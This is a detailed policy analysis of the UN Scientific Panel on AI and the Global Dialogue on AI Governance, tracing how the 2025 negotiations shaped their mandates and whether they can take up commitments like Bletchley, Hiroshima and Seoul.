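# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance: can they take up commitments made by smaller groups?

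## The two United Nations bodies and the commitments made outside them

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025. The Panel consists of 40 experts who review existing research on AI and write a yearly report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days, at which governments discuss AI governance with companies, academics and civil society groups. Neither body makes rules. Smaller groups of states and companies had already written most of the specific promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. They had promised, for instance, to test models before release, to publish what they found, and to hold back a model whose risks its developer cannot contain. Most of the UN's 193 member states had no part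 in writing those promises.

### How the two bodies came about

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary committee of experts, to propose international arrangements for governing AI. For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the committee checked which countries were parties to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including declarations from the first two AI summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were parties to all seven, and 118 countries were parties to none. Of the 54 countries in the UN's African Group, 48 had joined none, while all 29 countries in the Western European and Others Group had joined at least one.

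The committee recommended an independent scientific panel, modeled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel would survey AI's capabilities and risks each year and work with research efforts elsewhere. The committee also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue where states could compare their approaches and voluntarily report serious AI incidents.

Governments accepted both ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, reproduces the relevant paragraphs in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. In those paragraphs, governments decided that the Panel would make its assessments by "drawing on existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". This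 is the closest the founding texts come to instructing the Panel to use the work of outside initiatives.

Governments took another eleven months to agree the terms of reference. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, in which governments cut back an early plan for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The UN General Assembly then adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

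### What each body does

Panel members serve for three years in their personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The Assembly asked them for one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may inform policy decisions but not recommend a particular policy. They may also issue thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single subject. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

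The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly listed seven themes for that meeting, including safe and secure AI systems, open-source software, and interoperability (the ability of different countries' AI rules and tests to work together). Each Dialogue has two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate that summary as an agreed text. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will also hold consultations at which governments are to agree "common understandings on priority areas" as an input to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that review whether the two bodies continue. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so commitments about weapons fall outside their mandates.

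The consensus of August 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, a press summary of the meeting, the American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

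The Panel went ahead, and in March its members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as Co-Chairs, according to the United Nations' published answers about the body. In July, 163 countries sent delegations to the first Dialogue, held in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The timeline shows the UN's steps alongside those smaller groups took over the same period.

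| Date | At the United Nations | In smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Secretary-General sets up the High-level Advisory Body on AI | G7 leaders issue the Hiroshima code of conduct (30 October) |
| November 2023 | | Countries at the first AI summit agree the Bletchley Declaration (1–2 November) |
| May 2024 | | Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit (21 May) |
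| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report; the Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact (22 September) | |
| November 2024 | | AI safety institutes launch an international network (21 November) |
| February 2025 | | The OECD opens a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code (7 February) |
| August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 (26 August) | |
| September 2025 | A high-level meeting in New York launches the Dialogue; the call for Panel candidates opens (25 September) | |
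| February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members (12 February) | Countries at the AI Impact Summit agree the New Delhi declaration (19 February) |
| March 2026 | The Panel elects its Co-Chairs (3 March) | |
| July 2026 | The first Dialogue meets in Geneva; the Panel presents a preliminary report (6–7 July) | |
| October 2026 | The President of the Assembly appoints the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea (16 October) | |

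By December 2026, the Co-Chairs of the Geneva meeting had also published their summary. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about four months before the review.

### The commitments made elsewhere

A "club commitment" is a commitment or other output that a limited group of states, companies or institutes has agreed on. Six matter most here, and all are voluntary.

- The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI summit, in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. China and the United States both took part, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.
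- The Hiroshima code of conduct is the work of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to take eleven actions, such as independent testing and public reporting of a model's limits. Companies describe how they follow it through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which drew 25 reports in its first round.
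- The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The text, which an archive of AI policy documents keeps as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bound 16 companies in honour, though not in law, to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the number of participating organisations at 20.
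- The network of AI safety institutes links government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Commission founded it with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.
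- The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it around the Bletchley summit and, as a minister told the UK Parliament, put Bengio in charge. It is a piece of expert assessment with no signatories, which sets it apart from the other five.
- The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is the latest from the AI summits. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists as endorsers 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported a total of 91 a few days later.

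The Advisory Body's count of 118 excluded countries looks dated now that Bhutan, Fiji, Mozambique and many others have endorsed the New Delhi summit text. That text is much weaker than what the companies promised in Seoul, though. Its endorsers "take note of" a series of voluntary platforms and guidelines, and they ask nothing specific of the companies that build frontier models. The widest group produced the least demanding text, which is a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes 193 governments will agree to commitments as detailed as Seoul's. However, six outputs are too few to prove a rule, and the summits' hosts also changed the theme from safety to development.

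The United States and Paraguay both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a week after voting against the Panel's members. The United States was evidently willing to join a broad, non-binding statement on AI at a summit, which suggests that its objection is largely to the UN as the venue.

### Why an outside state might want the UN to take up a club's work, or might object

Access to information is probably the most practical reason for wanting the UN bodies to take up these commitments. The Seoul companies agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors", including their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. The first 16 companies are headquartered in six countries: Canada, China, France, the Republic of Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Every other government can expect only what the companies publish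 or share by private arrangement, even though people on its territory use the same models. The Panel cannot compel a company to disclose anything but, as the United Nations stresses, it can give its assessments to all member states at the same time. That would help a ministry without the staff to read fifty safety frameworks itself.

Another reason is standing. A government that was absent from Bletchley or Seoul has no right to ask a signatory what it has done about its promise, but at the Dialogue it can ask in front of everyone. The states at Bletchley gave grounds for such questions when they described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature".

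The case against adopting these commitments starts from the same exclusion. If governments at the UN adopt wording that seven or 28 countries settled earlier, the newcomers can make minor amendments, but others have already chosen the subject and the vocabulary. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq spoke for China and the G77, the negotiating group of 134 developing countries. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the Iraqi delegate insisted on the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping" AI governance and stressed sovereignty. A state can hold that view and object to who wrote the Seoul thresholds, even if it thinks the thresholds themselves are sensible.

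There is also competition for time, since the Dialogue lasts two days a year and the Panel writes one main report. According to the United Nations, at the vote on the Panel's members, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to acquire skills, computing power and institutions, as a "core issue". A government mainly worried about its lack of an AI industry may see time spent on testing frontier models as wasted. The two interests overlap in places, since the network of institutes lists sharing technical tools with countries at all levels of development among its four areas of work.

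States in the smaller groups also have reasons to hesitate. Once a text goes to the UN, the states that wrote it lose control of the wording, and a promise that was precise among ten parties may become vague.

### Four degrees of uptake

There are four degrees of "taking up" a smaller group's commitment, and they differ mainly in who has to act. The Seoul promise to set risk thresholds can illustrate all four.

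1. The Panel cites the output as evidence. In a passage on how companies manage risk, members could refer to the safety frameworks that the Seoul companies have published. Only the experts have to agree, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Because the Panel may not prescribe policy, a citation does not amount to a recommendation that other companies should set thresholds.
2. Participants discuss the output at the Dialogue. One minister or company representative who raises the Seoul thresholds from the floor is enough.
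3. A Co-Chairs' summary records it. Here two ambassadors decide. A sentence in the summary is evidence that the subject came up, and perhaps that many speakers favoured it, but no government has accepted the sentence as its own position.
4. Governments agree text based on it. This would happen if the common understandings of 2027, the outcome of the high-level review or a later Assembly resolution endorsed the Seoul commitments by name or repeated their substance, for example in a line that developers of frontier models should set risk thresholds in advance.

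An output need not go through these steps in order. A delegation can bring up the Hiroshima code even if the Panel has never cited it, and governments can borrow its wording without naming it. A shared topic is not enough to count as uptake. Safe AI is on the Dialogue's agenda and in nearly every club text, so a debate on safety counts only when somebody brings in the particular commitment or its distinctive content.

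Even the fourth degree creates no legal duty. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to member states on almost any subject, but it can bind them only on a few matters internal to the organisation, chiefly the budget. Within the UN, Resolution 79/325 works as a decision that established the two bodies and required the Secretary-General to find candidates for the Panel. It only "encourages" states and companies to act, so a government that supported the resolution can still skip the Dialogue, give no money and ignore whatever others agree there. The common understandings would carry even less formal weight, because the Assembly has so far described them only as an input to its review.

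The smaller groups' commitments are also voluntary, so putting one into a UN text would not change its legal force, but it would add the assent of governments that had no part in writing it. Such assent has sometimes led to binding treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a General Assembly resolution adopted in 1948, bound nobody, but states later wrote much of it into treaties that bind the countries that ratify them. The two main covenants were adopted in 1966 and entered into force in 1976.

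## How the 2025 negotiations narrowed both mandates

Each body's power to take up commitments made by smaller groups depends on its terms of reference, which governments negotiated between January and August 2025. Over an outline, a first draft and five revisions, negotiators dropped almost every reference to AI initiatives outside the UN, cut the Panel's task of assessing what AI systems can do, and confined both bodies to civilian AI. They clearly intended some of these limits, but others look more like the result of trimming a long text until everyone could accept it.

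### The sequence of drafts and who wanted what

Two ambassadors to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, ran the talks as co-facilitators, drafting the text and looking for wording that every government could accept. The official calendar, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), begins with a consultation on 17 January. The co-facilitators issued an outline called the Elements Paper on 28 February and the zero draft, the UN's name for a first full text, on 19 March. Governments read the zero draft five times, finishing on 12 May. They then read the first revision (rev1) three times in nine days and held a single consultation on the second. Companies and civil society groups had their own sessions on 18 February and 2 April, but none on any text after the zero draft.

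On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote to governments that the talks had reached their final stage. They put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Presumably at least one did, because a fifth revision followed, dated 1 August. In mid-August the President of the Assembly circulated that revision and a final draft, both attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

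The G77's main concern in the talks was development. In its opening statement in January, the Group of 77 (2025) emphasised the gap in digital infrastructure and skills, and it wanted governments to lead the Dialogue so that their priorities would be central to its outcomes. The European Union cared most about keeping the Panel scientifically independent and the Dialogue open to participants other than governments, as Denmark's representative explained at the adoption. Business groups wanted the UN to avoid repeating work already under way elsewhere and to include industry experts on the Panel. Civil society organisations wanted human rights written into both mandates, with safeguards against control by states or companies.

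The American position in August 2025 is harder to determine. The United Nations summary of the adoption meeting contains no American statement on the AI text. At the same meeting, the United States called for a recorded vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, arguing that it duplicated UN work. It could have opposed the AI text in the same way but did not.

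The table lists the versions in order. Its rev1 entry relies on CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project that tracked the talks. SDGs are the 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which all UN members adopted in 2015.

| Version | Work outside the UN | What the Panel assesses | Military AI | Purpose of the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
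| Elements Paper, 28 February | Panel draws on national, regional and international initiatives; Dialogue builds on other multilateral or regional processes | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks, with horizon scanning and early warnings | No limit | Cooperation, interoperability, SDGs, human rights |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Dialogue seeks synergies with UN initiatives only | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | No limit | Much the same, plus linguistic and cultural diversity |
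| Rev1, 15 May | None in CADE's summary | Opportunities, risks and impacts, from existing research | None in CADE's summary | Nine tasks, one of them SDGs and the digital divide |
| Rev2, 4 June | None | As rev1, in a non-prescriptive report | Preamble describes the Compact as non-military | Discussion in the service of SDGs and closing digital divides; six subjects |
| Rev3, 24 June | Existing UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms, for capacity-building only | As rev2 | Resolution "does not touch" military AI | As rev2, with a seventh subject on open software, data and models |
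| Rev4, 17 July | As rev3 | As rev2 | Activities of both bodies limited to the non-military domain | As rev3 |
| Adopted resolution, 26 August | As rev3 | As rev2 | As rev4 | As rev3 |

On these points, the adopted resolution matches the 17 July text. The later changes concerned how governments would agree common understandings in 2027 and how much say they would have over nominations to the Panel.

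### References to outside work

The talks started from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, in which governments had already decided that the Panel would draw on outside initiatives and research networks. The co-facilitators copied that phrase word for word into the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They also went further than the Compact by proposing that the Dialogue "build on other existing multilateral or regional AI governance processes". The G7's Hiroshima process would have fitted that description, and the AI summits arguably would have too, so either could have claimed a formal place in the Dialogue's work.

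When governments discussed the Elements Paper on 14 March, the Group of 77 (2025) strongly rejected the sentence next to that one, in which the co-facilitators suggested that the Dialogue look for synergies with AI initiatives inside the UN "with a view to combining existing meetings and fora". The G77 wanted a new platform with its own agenda and feared that the Dialogue would shrink into "a coordination mechanism". It did not object to building on processes outside the UN. It also wanted a government-only track of the Dialogue to cover "voluntary commitments". Nearly all the club commitments are voluntary, although the G77 may have had new ones in mind.

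Five days later the co-facilitators published the zero draft. It omitted the idea of merging meetings and both references to outside work. In their place, the Dialogue would encourage "synergies with all existing initiatives on AI at the United Nations". The drafters may have cut the outside processes to reassure the G77 about the Dialogue's independence, although the group had not asked for this in that statement. The drafters may also have simply been shortening the text.

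Business groups tried to reverse the omission. In its clause-by-clause comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) wanted the Panel to collate "information from other bodies such as the OECD and AI Safety Institutes", so that the UN would make existing knowledge usable rather than start its own research. The ICC worried about duplicated effort and conflicting conclusions from scientific bodies. It asked, for instance, how the Panel would relate to the scientific panel that advises the European Union's AI Office. It also asked how the Dialogue's plenary would build on the AI summits, and whether governments meant it "to complement or replace them".

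The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, made a similar but shorter request. It asked to add "and other relevant fora" after the reference to United Nations initiatives, and in its covering comments gave the OECD and the European Union as examples.

Civil society groups were on the same side, for different reasons. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three individual experts argued that the Dialogue should complement existing AI policy dialogues and pass their results to the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's long-running open meeting on internet policy. They feared that uncoordinated processes would fragment AI governance and make it harder for groups with little money to take part. Like the ICC, they also opposed any outcome that governments negotiated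 among themselves. The ICC did not want the Dialogue to get stuck in arguments about wording.

No later draft included any of the proposals to mention outside bodies, and by rev2 even the reference to synergies within the UN was gone. The ICC's question about the summits also went unanswered in the adopted text. The summits and the Dialogue have so far run in parallel.

Industry got part of what it wanted on research. The CCIA had proposed that the Panel should be "building on existing research", and from rev1 onwards the Panel's job was to synthesise and analyse existing research. In February the Group of 77 (2025) had instead asked for a Panel that could commission studies to fill gaps in knowledge, particularly for developing countries, and the Elements Paper had included "targeted research on capacity-building gaps". A Panel limited to existing research relies heavily on what others choose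 to study and publish. For frontier AI, those others include the companies and the safety institutes whose names the negotiators left out.

The negotiations also removed a less noticed link from the Dialogue back to the Panel. The zero draft required the Dialogue's Co-Chairs to pass participants' suggestions on to the Panel, and CADE reports the same duty in rev1. Under those drafts, if an AI safety institute had told the Dialogue that the Panel ought to examine the institute's test results, the Co-Chairs would have had to forward the suggestion. In rev2 the negotiators dropped that duty and had the Panel hear views at a meeting of the General Assembly, which the final text allows up to twice a year. The Panel's Co-Chairs can still listen to whoever they like in Geneva or New York, but the only feedback session in the resolution takes place in the General Assembly, a body of governments.

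### From capabilities and early warnings to a yearly summary

The Elements Paper would have had the Panel "regularly produce assessments of opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks", scan for future directions in AI, and give early warnings about fast-changing technologies. That mandate would have given the Panel an obvious reason to follow each new generation of frontier models.

The co-facilitators kept the word "capabilities" in the zero draft but replaced horizon scanning and early warnings with "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". According to CADE's summary, rev1 no longer included "capabilities" but still described the assessments as "timely and responsive". In rev2 the negotiators dropped those adjectives too, leaving the yearly report and optional thematic briefs.

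Neither the G77 nor the ICC had wanted this cut. In February the G77 had wanted the Panel's work to include "mapping and surveying current AI capabilities", identifying breakthroughs and covering the risks of emerging systems. It envisioned annual reports on capabilities, quarterly research digests and special reports on new trends. The ICC kept "capabilities" in its own rewrite of the clause. Developing countries' focus on development therefore does not explain the cut.

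A likelier explanation is that when the talks became difficult, the drafters went back to the Compact's wording, which every government had already accepted. The introduction to the Elements Paper had described "capability" assessments as part of what the Assembly decided in 2024, but the Compact has only "impact, risk and opportunity assessments". This explanation is an inference from the wording, since nobody appears to have published a reason for the change.

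The Panel can still draw on outside work about AI capabilities, but it has no standing duty to track them from year to year. AI safety institutes mostly test capabilities, such as whether a model can find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The Panel can hardly judge the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks without asking what the models can do, so it can discuss such tests when it assesses that risk. In the Compact, governments also promised to "assess the future directions and implications of artificial intelligence systems", which gives the Panel some basis for looking ahead. But if its members decide to spend the annual report on labour markets and language data, they will not have neglected any explicit requirement in the resolution.

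The idea of early warning remained in use outside the text. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres called the Panel "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. The Secretary-General cannot add to a mandate that governments have set, but his staff support the Panel, and his description may have affected who applied to join it and what they expected to do.

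### The non-military clause and what it leaves in

Governments had agreed in the Compact to pursue its goals "in the non-military domain". The Elements Paper and the zero draft omitted that limit. Negotiators then restored it in three steps, each firmer than the last.

In rev2 the drafters only described the Compact as an agreement on actions in the non-military domain. In rev3 they wrote that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes", which still left the Panel's experts free to write about military AI. In rev4 they removed that freedom by making whatever the Panel and the Dialogue do "limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted that wording almost unchanged.

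The G77 did not mention military AI in its statements of January, February, March and August 2025, which do not indicate who wanted the firmer wording. The clause directly conflicted with one civil society request. In their April letter, ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories had asked for mandates grounded in, among other things, international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict.

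Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, objected to the limit in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) after it appeared in rev2. It was concerned about dual-use AI, meaning systems with both civilian and military applications. If a delegation could call a system military because an army also used it, the clause might exclude many systems that affect human rights from discussion.

The wording of the final text gives some protection against this. It excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes", so the test is the purpose, not the type of system. On that reading, several cases are fairly easy. Commitments on autonomous weapons and debates about how an army selects targets are excluded. Software that police use to predict crime is covered, because policing is a civilian function in most countries. A commercial language model is also covered, even if a defence ministry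 has licensed it, but the ministry's own use is not.

Most of the club commitments on frontier AI concern general-purpose models that companies build and sell to the public, so the clause leaves them largely untouched. Commitments that deal with weapons in civilian hands are harder to classify. When a company tests whether its chatbot could help a private person make a biological weapon, the test concerns a weapon but is not military, because the company is trying to make a commercial product safe and the danger comes from a criminal. A state-run cyberattack using the same chatbot is less clearly non-military, since armies and intelligence services carry out many such attacks.

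The clause does not define "military", and the resolution names nobody to settle disputes about the term. The Panel's members must therefore judge for themselves, and the Dialogue's Co-Chairs will probably avoid subjects that a large state is likely to call military. This caution may bring about what Global Partners Digital feared, even though the wording does not require it.

### Development as the stated purpose

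In the zero draft, helping to achieve the SDGs was one of the Dialogue's several tasks, which also included sharing good practice, supporting human rights and fostering interoperability. According to CADE, Rev1 listed nine tasks with active verbs. For example, the Dialogue would "promote" transparency, strengthen safe AI systems and "foster" the compatibility of different countries' approaches.

In rev2, the drafters rewrote the paragraph to make the Dialogue a platform for discussion, meant to help AI "contribute to the implementation of the Sustainable Development Goals" and to close digital divides between and within countries. They turned its former tasks into a list of subjects that the discussion would include. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) points out that the new text no longer contained an explicit mandate for the Dialogue.

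The new wording made safe AI, human rights and interoperability subsidiary to development, at least grammatically. It also changed the Dialogue's intended role from fostering interoperability to discussing it, which probably hurts outside initiatives more. A duty to make national approaches compatible would have required some common standards, and the Hiroshima code and the safety institutes' testing methods were ready candidates. Under a mandate only to discuss compatibility, the Dialogue can hear a presentation on those methods without acting on them.

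The new purpose matched the G77's March request that both bodies keep their "focus in the area of sustainable development". Even so, Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June that the G77 and China could not support the rev2 draft and wanted arrangements that would help developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws.

One week later, rev3 came with several additions that look like an answer. The drafters expanded rev2's "capacity gaps" into a clause about bridging AI divides, gaining access to AI applications, and building skills in high-performance computing. They also added a separate paragraph on how UN agencies should support capacity-building, which they reworked in rev4. Open-source software, open data and open AI models became the seventh subject (Digital Watch, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). When the Assembly adopted the resolution,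 the Group of 77 (2025) called capacity-building the foremost of its "core priorities" and said that its flexibility on other points should not be mistaken for a compromise on that one.

Negotiators copied the capacity clause from the Compact, in which governments had promised to build capacity through "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". This brought a reference to work outside the UN system back into the resolution, but only for capacity-building. The network of AI safety institutes could use the clause by offering to train testers in countries that have no institute.

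The resolution's clause on open models is looser than the Compact's, in which governments committed to develop "safe and secure" open-source software, data, models and standards. The resolution omits "safe and secure". This may only be abbreviation, but it matters for commitments like the one companies made in Seoul to hold back a model if they cannot keep its risks below a set threshold. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back or control how people modify it. Countries without an AI industry often value open models for the same reason, since nobody can cut off their access. The Seoul thresholds are relevant to this subject, but a delegate who raises them will do so under a heading that covers the development of open models and does not mention their risks.

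None of this excludes safety, since the first of the seven subjects is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The UN had already linked that phrase to development. In the preamble, the Assembly recalled an earlier resolution on seizing the opportunities of such systems for sustainable development. A government can argue that unsafe models also harm people in poorer countries, perhaps more so if their regulators cannot test them. But safety has to share the available time with six other subjects.

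### The word "frontier"

The word "frontier" does not appear in the Elements Paper, the zero draft, rev2, rev3, rev4, the adopted resolution, the Compact's chapter on AI or CADE's summary of rev1. These texts also do not use the usual alternatives, "general-purpose" AI and "foundation models". The closest wording is "rapidly evolving AI technologies" in the Elements Paper and a reference to rapid advancements in the zero draft, both of which the negotiators later dropped.

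The word "frontier" never appeared in the drafts, so nobody had to remove it. The ICC mentioned AI safety institutes in its comments, but neither it nor the CCIA, the G77 or the civil society groups asked for a reference to frontier models. The absence is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the subject. It reflects more about who was negotiating and their starting point. The phrase "frontier AI" had become common in government documents through the Bletchley summit, which most UN members did not attend. The UN drafters were working from the Global Digital Compact, which treats AI as one part of digital cooperation, alongside connectivity and data governance.

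Resolution 79/325 does not single out frontier models. The omission has little legal effect, because the Panel's mandate is to assess research on artificial intelligence without qualification, which plainly includes the most capable models. But it leaves frontier models without any special priority. At Bletchley, governments said the most serious risks might arise from these models, which gave officials a reason to spend money and staff time on them. Under the resolution, anyone who wants the Panel to devote a chapter to frontier models, or the Dialogue to devote a session to them, must persuade the Panel's members or the Co-Chairs that the subject deserves it.

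### Does silence about outside work bar it?

The adopted resolution contains no general instruction to use, consult or build on AI initiatives outside the UN. A government that disliked a commitment made by a smaller group could reasonably argue that the omission was deliberate and that neither body should take it up.

Its best evidence is how the drafters used the Compact. They copied many of its clauses, including those on capacity-building, interoperability and human oversight. The paragraph that establishes the Panel closely follows the Compact's sentence, through "balanced geographic representation" and on to "promote scientific understanding". The Compact's sentence then gives an instruction to draw on national, regional and international initiatives, but in the resolution the drafters replaced this ending with a list of the Panel's tasks. They were working from that sentence, and business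 groups had reminded them of the subject in writing. The capacity clause adds to the suspicion, because lawyers often take the express mention of something in one place as a sign that the drafters meant to exclude it elsewhere.

The other reading is that the omission removed an instruction and left the bodies free to use outside work. This seems much the stronger view, because the negotiators wrote explicit prohibitions when they wanted to forbid something. The bodies may not deal with military AI, UN employees may not sit on the Panel, and the Panel's report may not be prescriptive. The negotiators wrote no such prohibition about the OECD, the summits or the safety institutes.

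The history of the phrase also weakens the argument from deletion. The phrase appeared in the Elements Paper, where the co-facilitators warned that the contents were not necessarily proposals for the text of a resolution. They left it out of the zero draft, and it does not appear in rev2, rev3 or rev4. Governments can hardly have rejected wording from a draft that never included it. Governments did decline the ICC's proposal, but naming the OECD in a UN text is awkward anyway, because most UN members do not belong to it.

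The negotiators dropped the reference to synergies with initiatives inside the UN. CADE noted that rev2 also removed the names of the UN's telecommunication agency, its educational and cultural organisation, and its office for digital technologies. If silence meant exclusion, the Panel and the Dialogue could not work with these UN initiatives and agencies either. Yet in the same resolution the Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue alongside the telecommunication agency's AI conference. CADE described rev2 as offering "fewer details" than earlier versions, and general shortening explains the missing names better than a plan to exclude anyone.

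Other parts of the resolution imply that both bodies can consider outside work. The Panel must synthesise "existing research", with no restriction on who produced it. It may also "consult informally with external experts", which would include researchers at safety institutes. At the Dialogue, governments are to share best practices and discuss the compatibility of "governance approaches". Nearly all such approaches come from individual states, regional bodies or groups like the G7, so governments would have to consider what those approaches contain to discuss whether they are compatible.

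Finally, the Assembly recalled the Compact and the decision to create the two bodies in its preamble, and it did not withdraw any part of the earlier agreement. A Panel member challenged for citing the International AI Safety Report can still point to the Compact's instruction to draw on international initiatives. Guterres, the UN's most senior official, took the permissive view at the launch meeting, where he told governments that the Dialogue would complement existing efforts, "including at the OECD, the G7, and regional organizations". He did not mention the AI summits or the safety institutes. His opinion does not bind the Assembly, and no government relied on it when agreeing to the resolution, since he spoke a month after the adoption.

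However, the resolution only permits the Panel to use the safety institutes' work. If it had kept the Compact's phrase, the Panel would have had to explain any report that ignored the institutes. Its members can now leave out that work without giving a reason, and a government that objects can cite only the Compact. Similarly, the Dialogue's Co-Chairs may invite the OECD to present its reporting framework, but they are not required to.

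## What the Scientific Panel may use as evidence

Resolution 79/325 neither requires nor forbids the use of outside work, so the Panel's 40 members choose their own sources. In the resolution's first three paragraphs, little more than a page, the General Assembly set out who the members are, what they may read and who hears from them. The members have had to work out much of the rest themselves.

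### Choosing the members

The Secretary-General published an open call, assessed the candidates and recommended a single list of 40, which the UN General Assembly appointed. The Assembly had told him to look for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and balance between regions and between women and men. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, so governments could nominate candidates but were not entitled to seats.

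In its call for candidates, the UN asked for specialists in foundation models, AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), risk assessment and standards, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The UN included foundation models even though the negotiators never wrote them into the mandate.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The members are 19 women and 21 men. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington. It ends about 17 months after the high-level review at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues.

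The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The resolution allows at most two members per nationality or affiliation, and Princeton University and ETH Zurich have also reached that limit. The nationality limit applies regardless of where members work, and those from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal all hold posts at European or North American universities. Where members work hardly matters for reading published papers, but it may matter more for finding evidence that never reached a journal, such as a health ministry's experience with a diagnostic tool.

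### Members who work for technology companies

In a June 2026 article, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The membership list supports his count. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. At least three more members hold posts at other companies: Andrei Neznamov at the Russian bank Sberbank, Román Orús at Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded, and Awa Bousso Dramé as chief executive of CoastGIS. Several of the academics have also founded or co-founded firms. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

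Industry members hold four of the Panel's 40 seats, too few to carry a vote. But Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed the Seoul commitments, so if the Panel ever assesses whether those commitments work, three of its members will be judging their own employers. The resolution caps how many members can share an affiliation but not how many can come from industry, so it would allow a Panel made up of two people from each of 20 companies.

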